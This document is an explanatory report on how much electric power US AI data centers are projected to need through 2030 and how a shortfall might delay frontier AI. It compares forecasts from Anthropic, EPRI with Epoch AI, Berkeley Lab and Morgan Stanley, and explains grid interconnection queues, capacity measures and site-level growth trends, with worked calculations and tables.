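# US power shortfalls for AI through 2030 and the delay they would cause

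## How AI's power needs and a power shortfall are measured

AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that draw electricity day and night. In the United States, technology companies want that electricity sooner than utilities can deliver it. Forecasters measure the need in gigawatts (GW), and their figures for 2028 and 2030 differ widely. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use or supply, about equal to the output of one large nuclear reactor. The practical question is how much later frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their day, would arrive if the US had less power than AI developers want by 2030.

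The shortfall is the gap between the power wanted by a date and the power available by then. The delay is the extra time until power, compute (the quantity of calculation available to train or run models) or capability reaches a stated level, compared with a country that had no shortfall. Much of the disagreement about the shortfall comes from forecasters counting different things.

### From the power plant to the chip

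Developers use compute for training, in which a model learns patterns from data, and for inference, in which a finished model answers users. A recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations on hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The final training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, and companies use many times as much compute as a final run takes on experiments and on models they never release. A short question to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, but ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users, and agents that work through long tasks need far more energy per request. A data center can divide its chips among these jobs, so a developer short of power has some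 choice about what to cut, and a shortfall does not necessarily reduce training.

Suppose a data center's facility power, the total power it receives, is one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Some of it goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the building's electrical equipment, and the rest, called IT power, runs the computing equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the ratio of facility power to IT power at 1.4 when an AI data center runs at its peak, which leaves 714 MW of IT power. Dividing by 1.14 to account for network switches and management machines leaves 627 MW for the servers. Dividing that by 1.53 to account for the servers' ordinary processors, storage and links between chips leaves about 410 MW for the GPUs.

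The first of those ratios, power usage effectiveness (PUE), varies with the builder. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, and this difference changes the ranking. By IT power, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle ranks first with about 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. At the default ratios, the whole Colossus 2 facility would need about 1,324 MW and New Carlisle 1,244 MW. Both rankings are uncertain because Epoch expects about a fifth of its site estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

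### Spare energy and missing capacity

Power is the rate of energy use, so a data center that draws one gigawatt (GW) continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. Annual energy use can be converted back to average power, but estimating connection capacity from it requires an assumption about how much of that capacity data centers use. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) estimate that all US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of 22 GW. Operators request more capacity from utilities than they use on average, because they want redundancy and room for maintenance. The researchers assume that data centers use about half of their connection capacity, which would put that capacity at 44 GW, but they caution that the true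 percentage is not well documented. If it were 60%, the capacity would be 37 GW.

The whole grid has the same gap between average and maximum demand. Apart from what batteries and reservoirs hold, electricity has to be produced at the moment customers use it, so a region needs enough power plants and lines for its hour of highest demand, often on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. Much of that equipment is little used for the rest of the year. On the main Texas grid, 42% of capacity went unused for half the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Those idle plants could supply a lot of energy, but a new data center that runs around the clock also draws its gigawatt in the hour of highest demand, when they are already running for other customers. The grid then has no spare capacity for the data center, despite having spare energy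 over the year, unless the data center agrees to use less in those few hours.

Planners therefore base their calculations on peak demand. They hold a reserve margin, which is capacity above the forecast peak, expressed as a percentage of that peak. They also distinguish a plant's nameplate capacity, the most it can produce under ideal conditions, from its accredited capacity, the part they count on when the grid is under most stress. Most of a gas plant's nameplate capacity is accredited, but little of a solar farm's is if the grid is most stressed after dark.

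### Waiting for a connection

A new power plant or a large new customer also has to go through interconnection, which is the study, approval and construction needed to connect it to the grid. For a power plant, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer files a request and joins a queue.
2. The grid operator carries out a system impact study. Engineers add the plant to a model of the grid at peak demand, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them.
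3. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator designs the physical connection and quotes a price for that too.
5. The developer signs an interconnection agreement, the utility builds the upgrades, and the plant starts up.

When a proposed plant withdraws, the upgrades it would have paid for disappear from the model, and the operator may have to study later applicants again, which can raise their costs. Works in Progress describes a wind farm whose upgrade bill rose in this way from $33.5 million to $99 million after it began operating. Most operators now study projects in clusters, which share the cost of big upgrades and are disrupted less when one project leaves. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, began one cluster in January 2024 with 306 projects. PJM's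 *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) records that 130 remained by the third phase. The impact studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or about 15 months in all before any construction.

In 2025, the median time from interconnection request to agreement was well over three years, and the median time from request to commercial operation was more than five, according to Berkeley Lab queue data that the American Public Power Association summarized in July 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for those finished in 2025. Waits are longer in PJM, where the average passed eight years in 2025, up from less than two in 2008, according to an analysis by the research organization RMI cited in Quartz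 (2026).

All these numbers reflect past conditions. A plant that finished in early 2026 after 4.8 years applied around 2021, before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) overhauled the rules in 2023. A plant that applies today may move faster, and there is some evidence of this. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months a year earlier, so operators seem to be weeding out weak projects sooner. The size of the queue is a poor guide to future supply. It held 1,919 GW in June 2026, but only 13% of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025.

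Data centers wait for grid connections in many queues, separate from those for generators. The US has no uniform process or timetable for connecting large customers, according to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG). FERC and the states regulate how generators connect, but authority over large customers is less clear and practice varies by utility. The sequence of application, studies, agreement and construction is similar, and construction is often the slowest part, according to Berkeley Lab's *Speed to Power* (2026). One utility, American Transmission Company, expects planning and study to take 6 to 18 months and construction to take another 18 to 60 months where a line needs extending, for a total of two to six and a half years.

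Average waits for whole markets fall in the same range but rest on weaker evidence. Nixon's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* cites the real-estate firm JLL for an average wait of over four years in the main US markets and seven in Northern Virginia. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor also gives seven years for a 100 MW connection from Dominion Energy, the utility there. Speculative requests lengthen these queues too. In April 2026, large customers were requesting about 410 GW in Texas, where demand has never exceeded about 86 GW.

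Builders move much faster than this. The largest sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* went from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies typically give two years' notice when they ask for power, according to an insurance executive in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The mismatch seldom causes blackouts, because utilities generally refuse customers they cannot serve reliably. A data center instead waits for full service, accepts a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained, or brings its own generators. Where a region has no capacity left, a data center may also have to wait until someone else's power plant gets through the queue for plants.

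In June 2026 FERC issued six orders telling the regional grid operators to connect large customers faster. The American Action Forum, a think tank, estimates that a national rule would have taken two to five years. PJM responded in November with a plan to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A faster study shortens only the first part of the wait, because crews still have to build the lines.

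### The power capacity of AI today

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying the number of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to include everything around the chip. The estimate assumes every chip is at full load at the same time, so actual use was lower. News reports tend to present such figures as actual use. Business Today (2026), covering Stanford's AI Index, says AI data centers "were using" 29.6 GW, with 11.8 GW going to the chips. The first number is 2.5 times the second, which suggests that both come from Epoch's estimate and don't independently confirm it.

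The total is now almost a year old and certainly too low. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Power rises more slowly than computing because AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ostrovsky estimates that data center power requirements about double every year. If that held through 2026, the world total would be approaching 60 GW, though this is an extrapolation, not a count.

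The US figure is vaguer than the world total. Ostrovsky writes that a large share of the world total is in the US and that AI uses a few percent of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues' figures for 2024 put one percent of US electricity at an average of about 4.7 GW. Two to four percent would therefore be 9 to 19 GW on average through the year, and capacity would be higher. In August 2025, Epoch and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, put US capacity at only about 5 GW, according to Modern Power Systems. That is a sixth of Epoch's world total for December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with "a large share". The later estimate, which is built up from chip sales, seems to be the better guide.

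### Why published figures differ

Five choices explain much of the spread between one published figure and another.

- Some forecasters count AI and others count all data centers. For 2025 the research firm Gartner gives 104 GW for all the world's data centers, in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026), more than three times Epoch's figure for AI.
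- The area may be the US or the world. Works in Progress cites a projection of 100 GW in 2030 for AI worldwide, while Ostrovsky gives 100 GW as what AI data centers in the US alone could demand by then.
- A figure may be a total or an addition. PJM's 2025 forecast has data centers adding about 30 GW in its region between 2024 and 2030, on top of those already running. Epoch's 30 GW is everything in the world at the end of 2025.
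- Supply may be nameplate or accredited. The 1,919 GW in the queues is nameplate capacity, and more than a third of it is solar.
- Demand may be facility power or IT power. Epoch itself uses the first for its world total and the second for its ranking of sites.

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose US AI data centers draw 28 GW of facility power today and developers want 84 GW by 2030, an increase of 56 GW. At a PUE of 1.4, that increase provides 40 GW of IT power. Suppose also that companies build new plants with 49 GW of nameplate capacity, planners accredit 42 GW of it, and all the new power goes to AI.

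| Basis | Addition wanted | Addition supplied | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power, nameplate supply | 56 GW | 49 GW | 7 GW |
| Facility power, accredited supply | 56 GW | 42 GW | 14 GW |
| IT power, accredited supply | 40 GW | 30 GW | 10 GW |

All three shortfalls are arithmetically correct for the same plants and data centers. The last two are the same result in different units, since developers want 84 GW of facility power, or 60 GW of IT power, and a sixth of it is missing either way. The 7 GW in the first row is only a twelfth of the facility power developers want. Converting units can't reconcile it with the other two, because it assumes that every new plant produces its maximum in the hour when the grid has the least spare capacity.

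## Projections from training runs by Anthropic, EPRI and Epoch AI

In reports from the summer of 2025, Anthropic expected US AI to need 50 GW of power by 2028, while EPRI, working with Epoch AI, expected it to need that much by 2030. At the growth rates behind EPRI's figure, US AI would have only 22 to 25 GW at the start of 2028. The reports differ more on the power of a single training run in 2028, which Anthropic puts at 5 GW and EPRI at 1 to 2 GW.

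### How Anthropic reached 50 GW

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) is a policy paper about how the federal government could speed up the construction of data centers, power plants and power lines. It estimates that US AI will need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. Anthropic based this estimate on three outside forecasts and the US share of the world's data center power use, which is almost half, rather than on a model of its own. It chose a round figure toward the bottom of what the forecasts imply.

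The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in early 2024 that AI would need about 80 GW of IT power worldwide by 2028, including 56 GW in the US. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the US figure becomes 67 to 78 GW of facility power. RAND, a policy research organization, projected 117 GW for AI worldwide, and a US share of 45 to 50% would be 53 to 59 GW. Berkeley Lab expected all US data centers to need 74 to 132 GW in 2028. Anthropic attributes most of that to AI, which would mean at least 37 to 66 GW. Of these US estimates for AI, only the lower part of the range based on Berkeley Lab's forecast is below 50 GW.

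The agreement is a little weaker than it looks. RAND and Berkeley Lab both project chip production or sales forward, so a slump in the chip market would lower both figures. Forecasts had also risen quickly. In 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric projected only 14 to 19 GW of AI power demand worldwide in 2028. Anthropic's figure is partly a goal. The company argues that the US must keep pace with global AI growth to stay at the frontier, which would take roughly 50 GW. If companies put more of their data centers abroad, the US could end up with less than 50 GW even if the world forecasts were right.

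Anthropic also estimates demand from the power needed for single training runs. It expects to use a 2 GW data center for one run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center in 2028. A handful of US companies would want similar capacity, so it estimates that frontier training will need 20 to 25 GW in total, or 5 GW for each of four or five companies. It adds that many people expect inference to use at least as much power as training. If inference uses the same amount, the total is 40 to 50 GW, close to the figure Anthropic drew from the outside forecasts.

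This second calculation depends heavily on the 5 GW figure. Anthropic supports it with its own projections, a law firm's account of what leading AI companies expect, and an October 2024 article by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta. Anthropic says the outside sources expect a 5 GW data center by 2028 to 2030, and it uses 2028 in its calculation. If each training run used only 2 GW by then, the same calculation would give 8 to 10 GW for frontier training, or 16 to 20 GW with an equal amount for inference. However, the calculation leaves out experiments and smaller models, which would raise the total. Anthropic's own plans for 2027 and 2028 are also conditional, and hold "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential". They describe what the company would like to use, so a power shortage could prevent them from coming true even if the demand was real.

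### Anthropic's changing dates and its interest as a buyer

In a submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic (2025) projected that training a single frontier model would take about 5 GW by 2027, and suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by the same year. Anthropic's July paper instead projected 2 GW for a training run in 2027 and 5 GW for one in 2028. The March submission also described "networked computing clusters", which could be in several places, whereas the July paper describes a 5 GW data center.

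In a February 2026 statement about electricity prices, Anthropic wrote that the US AI sector will need at least 50 GW "over the next several years" and that training one frontier model will "soon require gigawatts of power". The statement gives no year for either projection, so it doesn't confirm or withdraw the 2028 date for the 50 GW. Anthropic may have come to expect the 50 GW later than 2028, or it may have used looser wording for a general audience.

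Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. Epoch AI lists it as a user of New Carlisle and Colossus 2, the two largest AI data centers, and the company also develops sites with partners. In its July paper, Anthropic asks the government for federal land, faster permits, help with transmission lines and loan guarantees for equipment makers. A large estimate of need strengthens all of these requests. In its February statement, the company promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centers require, which makes it a large customer for grid construction as well as electricity.

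That is a reason to check Anthropic's numbers, but as a big buyer it presumably has good information that outsiders lack about the data centers it has reserved for the next year or two. It has no such advantage in estimating what all its competitors will need in 2028, and it relied mostly on published forecasts for that estimate.

### How EPRI reached 50 GW

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), which Epoch AI prepared, assumes that AI data centers had 10 GW of capacity worldwide in 2025 and assigns half of this, 5 GW, to the US. That share is a judgment. The International Energy Agency attributed 45% of all data center energy use to the US, but the US had 75% of the computing performance in a dataset of AI supercomputers.

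EPRI then projects the total to 2030 in four ways.

| Basis for the growth rate | Growth per year | World in 2030 | US in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia computing power, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Aggressive expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Data center spending keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of spending | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

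The top row starts from the computing power of installed Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3-fold a year, while chips' computing per watt was growing about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 2.3 by 1.4 gives annual growth in power use of 1.64-fold, or 64%. Over five years, that turns 10 GW into just under 120 GW.

The projection of exactly 50 GW for the US is harder to reproduce. If the world's 10 GW grew by 40% a year, it would reach 54 GW by 2030. EPRI's footnote instead describes adding 14 GW in 2025 and increasing the annual addition by 40% each year through 2029, which comes to about 160 GW. The published world figure of 100 GW lies between the two. The US projections are also proportional to the assumed US share of the world total. If that share were 75% instead of 50%, the four projections would range from 45 to 105 GW. "More than 50 GW" is thus a reasonable summary of a wide range, and EPRI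 says that the individual projections are not robust evidence about the end of the decade.

### From 100 MW to 4 or 16 GW for one training run

EPRI's forecast for a single run has a clearer derivation. A training run needs a certain amount of compute. A developer can supply it with many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer, and more efficient chips need less power for the same work. The peak power therefore grows as follows:

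growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in computing per watt)

EPRI first applies this calculation to past growth. If compute grows 4-fold a year, run length by 26% and efficiency by 40%, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27-fold a year. That is close to the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch measured for frontier runs between 2018 and 2025, so the three factors explain the trend reasonably well. The forecast then follows these steps.

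1. **Starting power.** xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. GPT-4 had used about 22 MW two years earlier. EPRI fits a line through the largest runs and adjusts it upward to represent the very largest, which puts the trend at about 80 MW at the start of 2025.
2. **Compute.** Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9.
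3. **Efficiency.** One dataset of 47 chips shows efficiency rising 26% a year, and a smaller set of nine widely used AI chips shows 40%. EPRI averages them to 33%. Developers are also moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which take less work to process. If this doubles efficiency over five years, the annual rate becomes 52%.
4. **Run length.** Many frontier runs last about 100 days. Runs had been lengthening by 26 to 50% a year, but a run of more than about 15 months makes little sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time. Developers also want to release models quickly. EPRI therefore assumes growth of only 10 to 20% a year.
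5. **Annual growth in power.** With the middle value of each range, the result is 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. EPRI draws random values from all three ranges and finds that 80% of the results fall between 2.2 and 2.9.
6. **Power in 2030.** Five years of 2.2-fold growth turns 80 MW into 4.1 GW. Five years of 2.9-fold growth turns it into 16.4 GW.

Most of the difference between the report's 4 GW and 16 GW projections comes from the assumed growth in compute. Changing one assumption at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, shows this. With all the assumptions at their middle values, the projection is about 9 GW.

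| Assumption changed | Lower power in 2030 | Higher power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 3.6-fold or 4.9-fold a year | 4 GW | 19 GW |
| Efficiency grows 52% or 33% a year | 6 GW | 13 GW |
| Run length grows 20% or 10% a year | 7 GW | 11 GW |

An annual growth factor of 4.9 is only 36% higher than one of 3.6, but over five years the difference compounds to a factor of 4.7. By comparison, whether developers adopt 8-bit training makes only a twofold difference.

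The true uncertainty is wider than 4 to 16 GW, especially on the low side. Epoch's interval of 3.6 to 4.9 covers only the uncertainty in measuring past growth, not the possibility that the trend ends. If compute grew 3-fold a year and the other assumptions kept their middle values, a run in 2030 would need only 1.7 GW. EPRI acknowledges that growth of about 4-fold a year has to slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s. The Memphis cluster behind Grok 3 cost an estimated $7 billion, and clusters on the projected path would cost hundreds of billions by 2030. The forecast also leaves out limits on power supply, and EPRI writes that it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030.

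Treating the three factors separately has another problem. EPRI expects power to grow faster than in the past mainly because run lengths can't keep increasing at the old rate. This assumes that developers will compensate by building larger clusters, but they might accept less compute instead. EPRI therefore also gives the historical rate of 2.2-fold a year as a more conservative forecast. The power capacity of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly still, at 1.95-fold a year. At that rate, 80 MW would grow to about 2.3 GW in 2030.

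The case for continued growth is that it continued through the change from image recognition to language models, and while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained competitive models with about a tenth of the usual compute in early 2025, the large US technology companies raised their spending. Developers seem to have used efficiency gains more to train better models than to save electricity. This is decent evidence for another year or two of growth, but weaker evidence for five.

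### The largest sites since 2024

Companies rarely disclose how much power a training run uses, but large data centers are hard to hide, so Epoch AI estimates their capacity from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. It estimates that the record for IT power at one site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 398 MW in June 2025 and 946 MW in June 2026. The record doubled about every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months.

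In September 2026 the record was still about 0.95 GW. After another 24 months, or 2.4 doublings, it would be 5.3 times as high, reaching 5.0 GW in September 2028, with a confidence interval of 3.4 to 7.6 GW. This matches Anthropic's 5 GW but is weak support for it, because the extrapolation rests on only six records in two years, and in two of those cases New Carlisle broke its own record.

The sites now under construction give a different picture.

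| Estimate for a single run or site | Date | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast for one run | 2028 | – | 5 GW |
| EPRI's forecast for one run | By 2028 | – | 1–2 GW |
| Epoch's ten-month doubling | September 2028 | 5.0 GW | 6–7 GW |
| Largest site that Epoch tracks | May 2028 | 2.3 GW | 2.7–3.2 GW |

The largest site in the table is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Anthropic does not say whether its 5 GW is facility or IT power. The table uses facility power, the more favorable reading, and Fairwater would still provide only about 55 to 65% of the 5 GW. Meta's Hyperion and the expanded New Carlisle, which Epoch expects earlier in 2028, are smaller. All three are about half the size the trend predicts for their dates.

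Epoch's dates can be off by six months, and its power estimates also have errors. When Epoch allowed for both, the record's past growth rate ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and at the slower rates the planned sites would be on trend. In a fit that includes the planned sites, the record doubles only about every 20 months from late 2026, but Epoch calls this weak evidence of a slowdown.

A 5 GW training run at one site in 2028 now looks unlikely, and construction times strengthen the evidence for that year. Anthropic expects a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a 5 GW site for September 2028 should be visibly under construction by now. Epoch believes it has found most of the sites that will set records through 2028. A company could still expand an existing site unexpectedly fast, or train one model across several sites, as the March 2025 submission allowed.

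The forecast of 2 GW for 2027 has held up better. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, ahead of New Carlisle. It had earlier projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, which would be about 2.1 GW of facility power at a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.4. Compute trends suggest a similar number. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.475 million, so at its present efficiency such a run would need 2.1 GW of IT power.

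Other near-term plans have also mostly come true. In August 2025, EPRI's list of the largest planned data centers put OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas at 1.2 GW by 2026. By November 2026 the site had 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.15 GW for the whole facility if total power is 1.4 times IT power. Plans that companies had already begun to build were more accurate than trends or targets three years ahead.

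The sites also provide a check on EPRI's assumptions. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Power at the record site grew 2.3-fold a year, so computing per watt improved by about 43% a year, well within EPRI's range of 33 to 52%. If a single training run used the whole record site each time and runs became 10 to 20% longer every year, compute per run would grow 3.6-fold to 3.9-fold a year. That is in the lower part of EPRI's range for compute, which suggests that a run in 2030 would need closer to 4 GW than 16 GW.

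Extending the site record to 2030 gives almost the same range. Starting from 0.95 GW in September 2026, IT power would reach about 15 GW in January 2030 if it doubled every ten months, or about 4 GW if it doubled every 20 months. The sites due in 2028 are the best available evidence about which pace will hold, and so far they point to the slower one.

### National capacity since 2025

While the largest sites may be slowing, total AI capacity has grown faster than EPRI expected. Annual growth of 64 to 70% would have raised worldwide capacity from 10 GW at the start of 2025 to 16 or 17 GW by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW, nearly twice as much, partly because its estimate covers more chipmakers. But EPRI had also noted that its method could understate growth at first, because the $371 billion that large technology companies planned to invest in 2025 could pay for about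 10 GW, as much as EPRI thought existed in total.

If half of the 30 GW was in the US, the country had about 15 GW at the end of 2025. Growth of about 35% a year would bring that to 50 GW by the start of 2030, and about 49% a year would do so by the end of 2028. Both rates are below the annual doubling that Ostrovsky estimated.

A more recent estimate can be made from the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, which it put at a combined 20.4 GW of facility power in late November 2026. In September, when its database had 86 sites, it estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute. If the 99 sites hold 44% of the world's AI power capacity, the world total is about 46 GW, and the US total is about 23 GW if the US has half. The sites added since September have probably raised the share covered, which would lower both totals, but a US share above half would raise the US figure. US capacity would have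 to grow about 45% a year to go from 23 GW to 50 GW by the end of 2028. Reaching 50 GW by the start of 2028 would require capacity to double in 13 months.

Anthropic's projection of the national total is therefore more plausible than its projection of a 5 GW data center, if "by 2028" means by the end of that year. EPRI's date of 2030 looks too late because its projection started from too small a base. Utilities may still be unable to supply the power, but chip purchases and construction since 2025 make 50 GW a believable estimate of how much developers want.

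### Reinforcement learning and inference

The national total can grow quickly without any single site growing as fast, because developers have changed how they use their chips. Until recently, most training compute went to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of human-written text. The chips have to share updates to the model constantly, so developers have preferred to put them in one place. A pretraining run that needs four times as much compute therefore tends to need a much larger data center.

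Developers use reinforcement learning to train models that reason through problems. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes a large part of the compute and is essentially the same work as answering users. Many copies of the model can do this work in different buildings, sending back results and periodically receiving an updated model. EPRI notes that this kind of training may use different infrastructure from pretraining and could make it easier to spread a run over several sites.

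Generating attempts at other sites weakens the link between compute growth and the size of a single data center, and the forecast of 4 to 16 GW depends on that link. If a run needs 9 GW in 2030 and half of the work is generating attempts elsewhere, the main site needs 4.5 GW. The developer still wants 9 GW in total, but can look for it in several regions and use data centers it already has.

Public estimates of individual training runs also suggest that the size of the largest run is no longer a good measure of progress. *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that reproduces Epoch's model data, puts GPT-5 at roughly 6 × 10^25 calculations, about a sixth of the 4 × 10^26 estimated for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The largest run it lists is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. If the largest run had kept growing 4.2-fold a year since then, it would have reached almost 4 × 10^27 by December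 2026. Developers disclose so little that such a run may well exist. But GPT-5 shows that a company can release a better model without a larger training run, and the simple trend does not account for this.

EPRI considered this possibility in 2025 and expected training compute to keep growing anyway. Reinforcement learning works better with more compute. A company that spends heavily on inference also has a reason to spend on training, since a better model can give equally good answers with less compute. Epoch, in an analysis that EPRI cites, concludes that a developer should spend similar amounts on training and inference. These are good arguments that training as a whole will remain a large user of power, but they do not show that each run will occupy one enormous site.

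The division between training and inference is uncertain. OpenAI projected that in 2024 it would spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. In 2022, Google reported that inference had used 60% of its machine-learning energy over three years, and researchers at Facebook reported a split of 70% for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments. All of these figures predate the widespread use of reasoning models, and the two from 2022 also predate ChatGPT's success.

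The size of a training run depends heavily on how power is divided between training and inference. If US AI had the 50 GW Anthropic asked for and half of it went to training, five leading companies would have 5 GW each. If 70% went to inference, they would have 3 GW each for all their training, including experiments and smaller models, and a typical leading company could not do a 5 GW run.

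## Projections from chip shipments by Berkeley Lab and Morgan Stanley

Berkeley Lab and the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimate power demand from the number of chips that manufacturers expect to sell. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that all US data centers will need 148 GW of grid connections in 2030. Morgan Stanley compares its demand forecast with the power available, and its published estimates of the shortfall through 2028 range from 9 to 49 GW. Much of that spread depends on which sources of power the bank had already subtracted from demand.

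### From a chip forecast to gigawatts

The calculation is a chain of multiplications. With round, hypothetical numbers, it goes like this.

1. **Chips in use.** Each year the forecaster adds new shipments to the chips already running and removes those that have reached the end of their lives. Suppose this leaves 16 million AI chips worldwide.
2. **Power of the servers.** At eight chips per server, that makes 2 million servers. If each has a rated power (its maximum draw) of 10 kilowatts, they need 20 GW.
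3. **Other equipment.** Storage and networking add a quarter, for 25 GW of IT power.
4. **Cooling and losses.** At a PUE of 1.2, the data centers need 30 GW of facility power.
5. **US share.** If 60% of the chips are in the US, the country needs 18 GW.
6. **Average use.** Suppose the servers work half the time at full power and draw 20% of it when idle. They then average 60% of their maximum. If the rest of the building follows the same pattern, the US average is 10.8 GW, or 95 TWh a year.

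| Assumption changed | US maximum | US average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 GW | 10.8 GW |
| 20% fewer chips, or 20% less power per server | 14.4 GW | 8.6 GW |
| US share of 50% instead of 60% | 15.0 GW | 9.0 GW |
| PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2 | 21.0 GW | 12.6 GW |
| Servers busy 30% of the time instead of 50% | 18.0 GW | 7.9 GW |
| Idle servers draw 30% of full power instead of 20% | 18.0 GW | 11.7 GW |

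Errors multiply, so 20% fewer chips and a US share of 50% would together cut the maximum from 18 to 12 GW. They can also cancel out. Smith and colleagues report that market analysts recently cut their forecasts of 2030 AI chip shipments by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer and more powerful chips. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but not the power of each would greatly underestimate the total.

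The US share is harder to check. Morgan Stanley uses 60%, while Anthropic put the US share of data center power at almost half. Berkeley Lab assigns all the world's custom AI chips to the US, although Google rents out time on its custom chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

### Berkeley Lab's forecasts for 2028 and 2030

In December 2024, Berkeley Lab projected that data centers would use 6.7 to 12% of US electricity by 2028. The 74 to 132 GW that Anthropic cited for 2028 came from this work. The low end assumed low values for every uncertain factor and the high end assumed high values, so the range had no central estimate.

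Berkeley Lab's update, published in June 2026 with shipment data through November 2025, projects that AI chip shipments will grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. It projects that data centers of all kinds will use 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of the old range, and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. The 2030 figure equals an average draw of 74 GW. If data centers use half their connection capacity on average, as the researchers again assume, they would need 148 GW of capacity.

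They also varied some assumptions one at a time. The capacities below follow their rule that connections scale with the amount of equipment, not with how heavily it is used.

| Scenario for 2030 | Electricity use | Connection capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 649 TWh | 148 GW |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | 132 GW |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | 151 GW |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | 135 GW |
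| Inference servers are busier and draw more when idle | 782 TWh | 148 GW |

With every factor at its extreme, the range is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3% of US electricity. The 50% assumption affects connection capacity more than any of these scenarios does. At 60%, the central forecast would need 123 GW instead of 148 GW. Smith and colleagues note that the industry is trying to raise this percentage.

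Some changes since 2024 raise projected power demand, while others lower it. The update raises it by including custom chips such as Google's and using the higher power ratings of newer Nvidia servers. But it also assumes that servers running inference will be busy only 20% of the time by 2030, down from 40% in the earlier work. Industry experts told the researchers that companies build enough servers for peak hours and leave many idle the rest of the time. Nobody has published measurements that could confirm this. Developers could also use the idle servers for reinforcement learning, so 20% may be too low.

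The assumption matters because Berkeley Lab expects about 80% of AI server power to go to inference in 2030. AI servers would then use 55% of all data center electricity, an average of 41 GW before cooling. Because the servers would be idle so much of the time, their combined rated power would be more than twice that. Comparing Berkeley Lab's average with Anthropic's 50 GW of capacity would therefore understate how much higher Berkeley Lab's forecast is.

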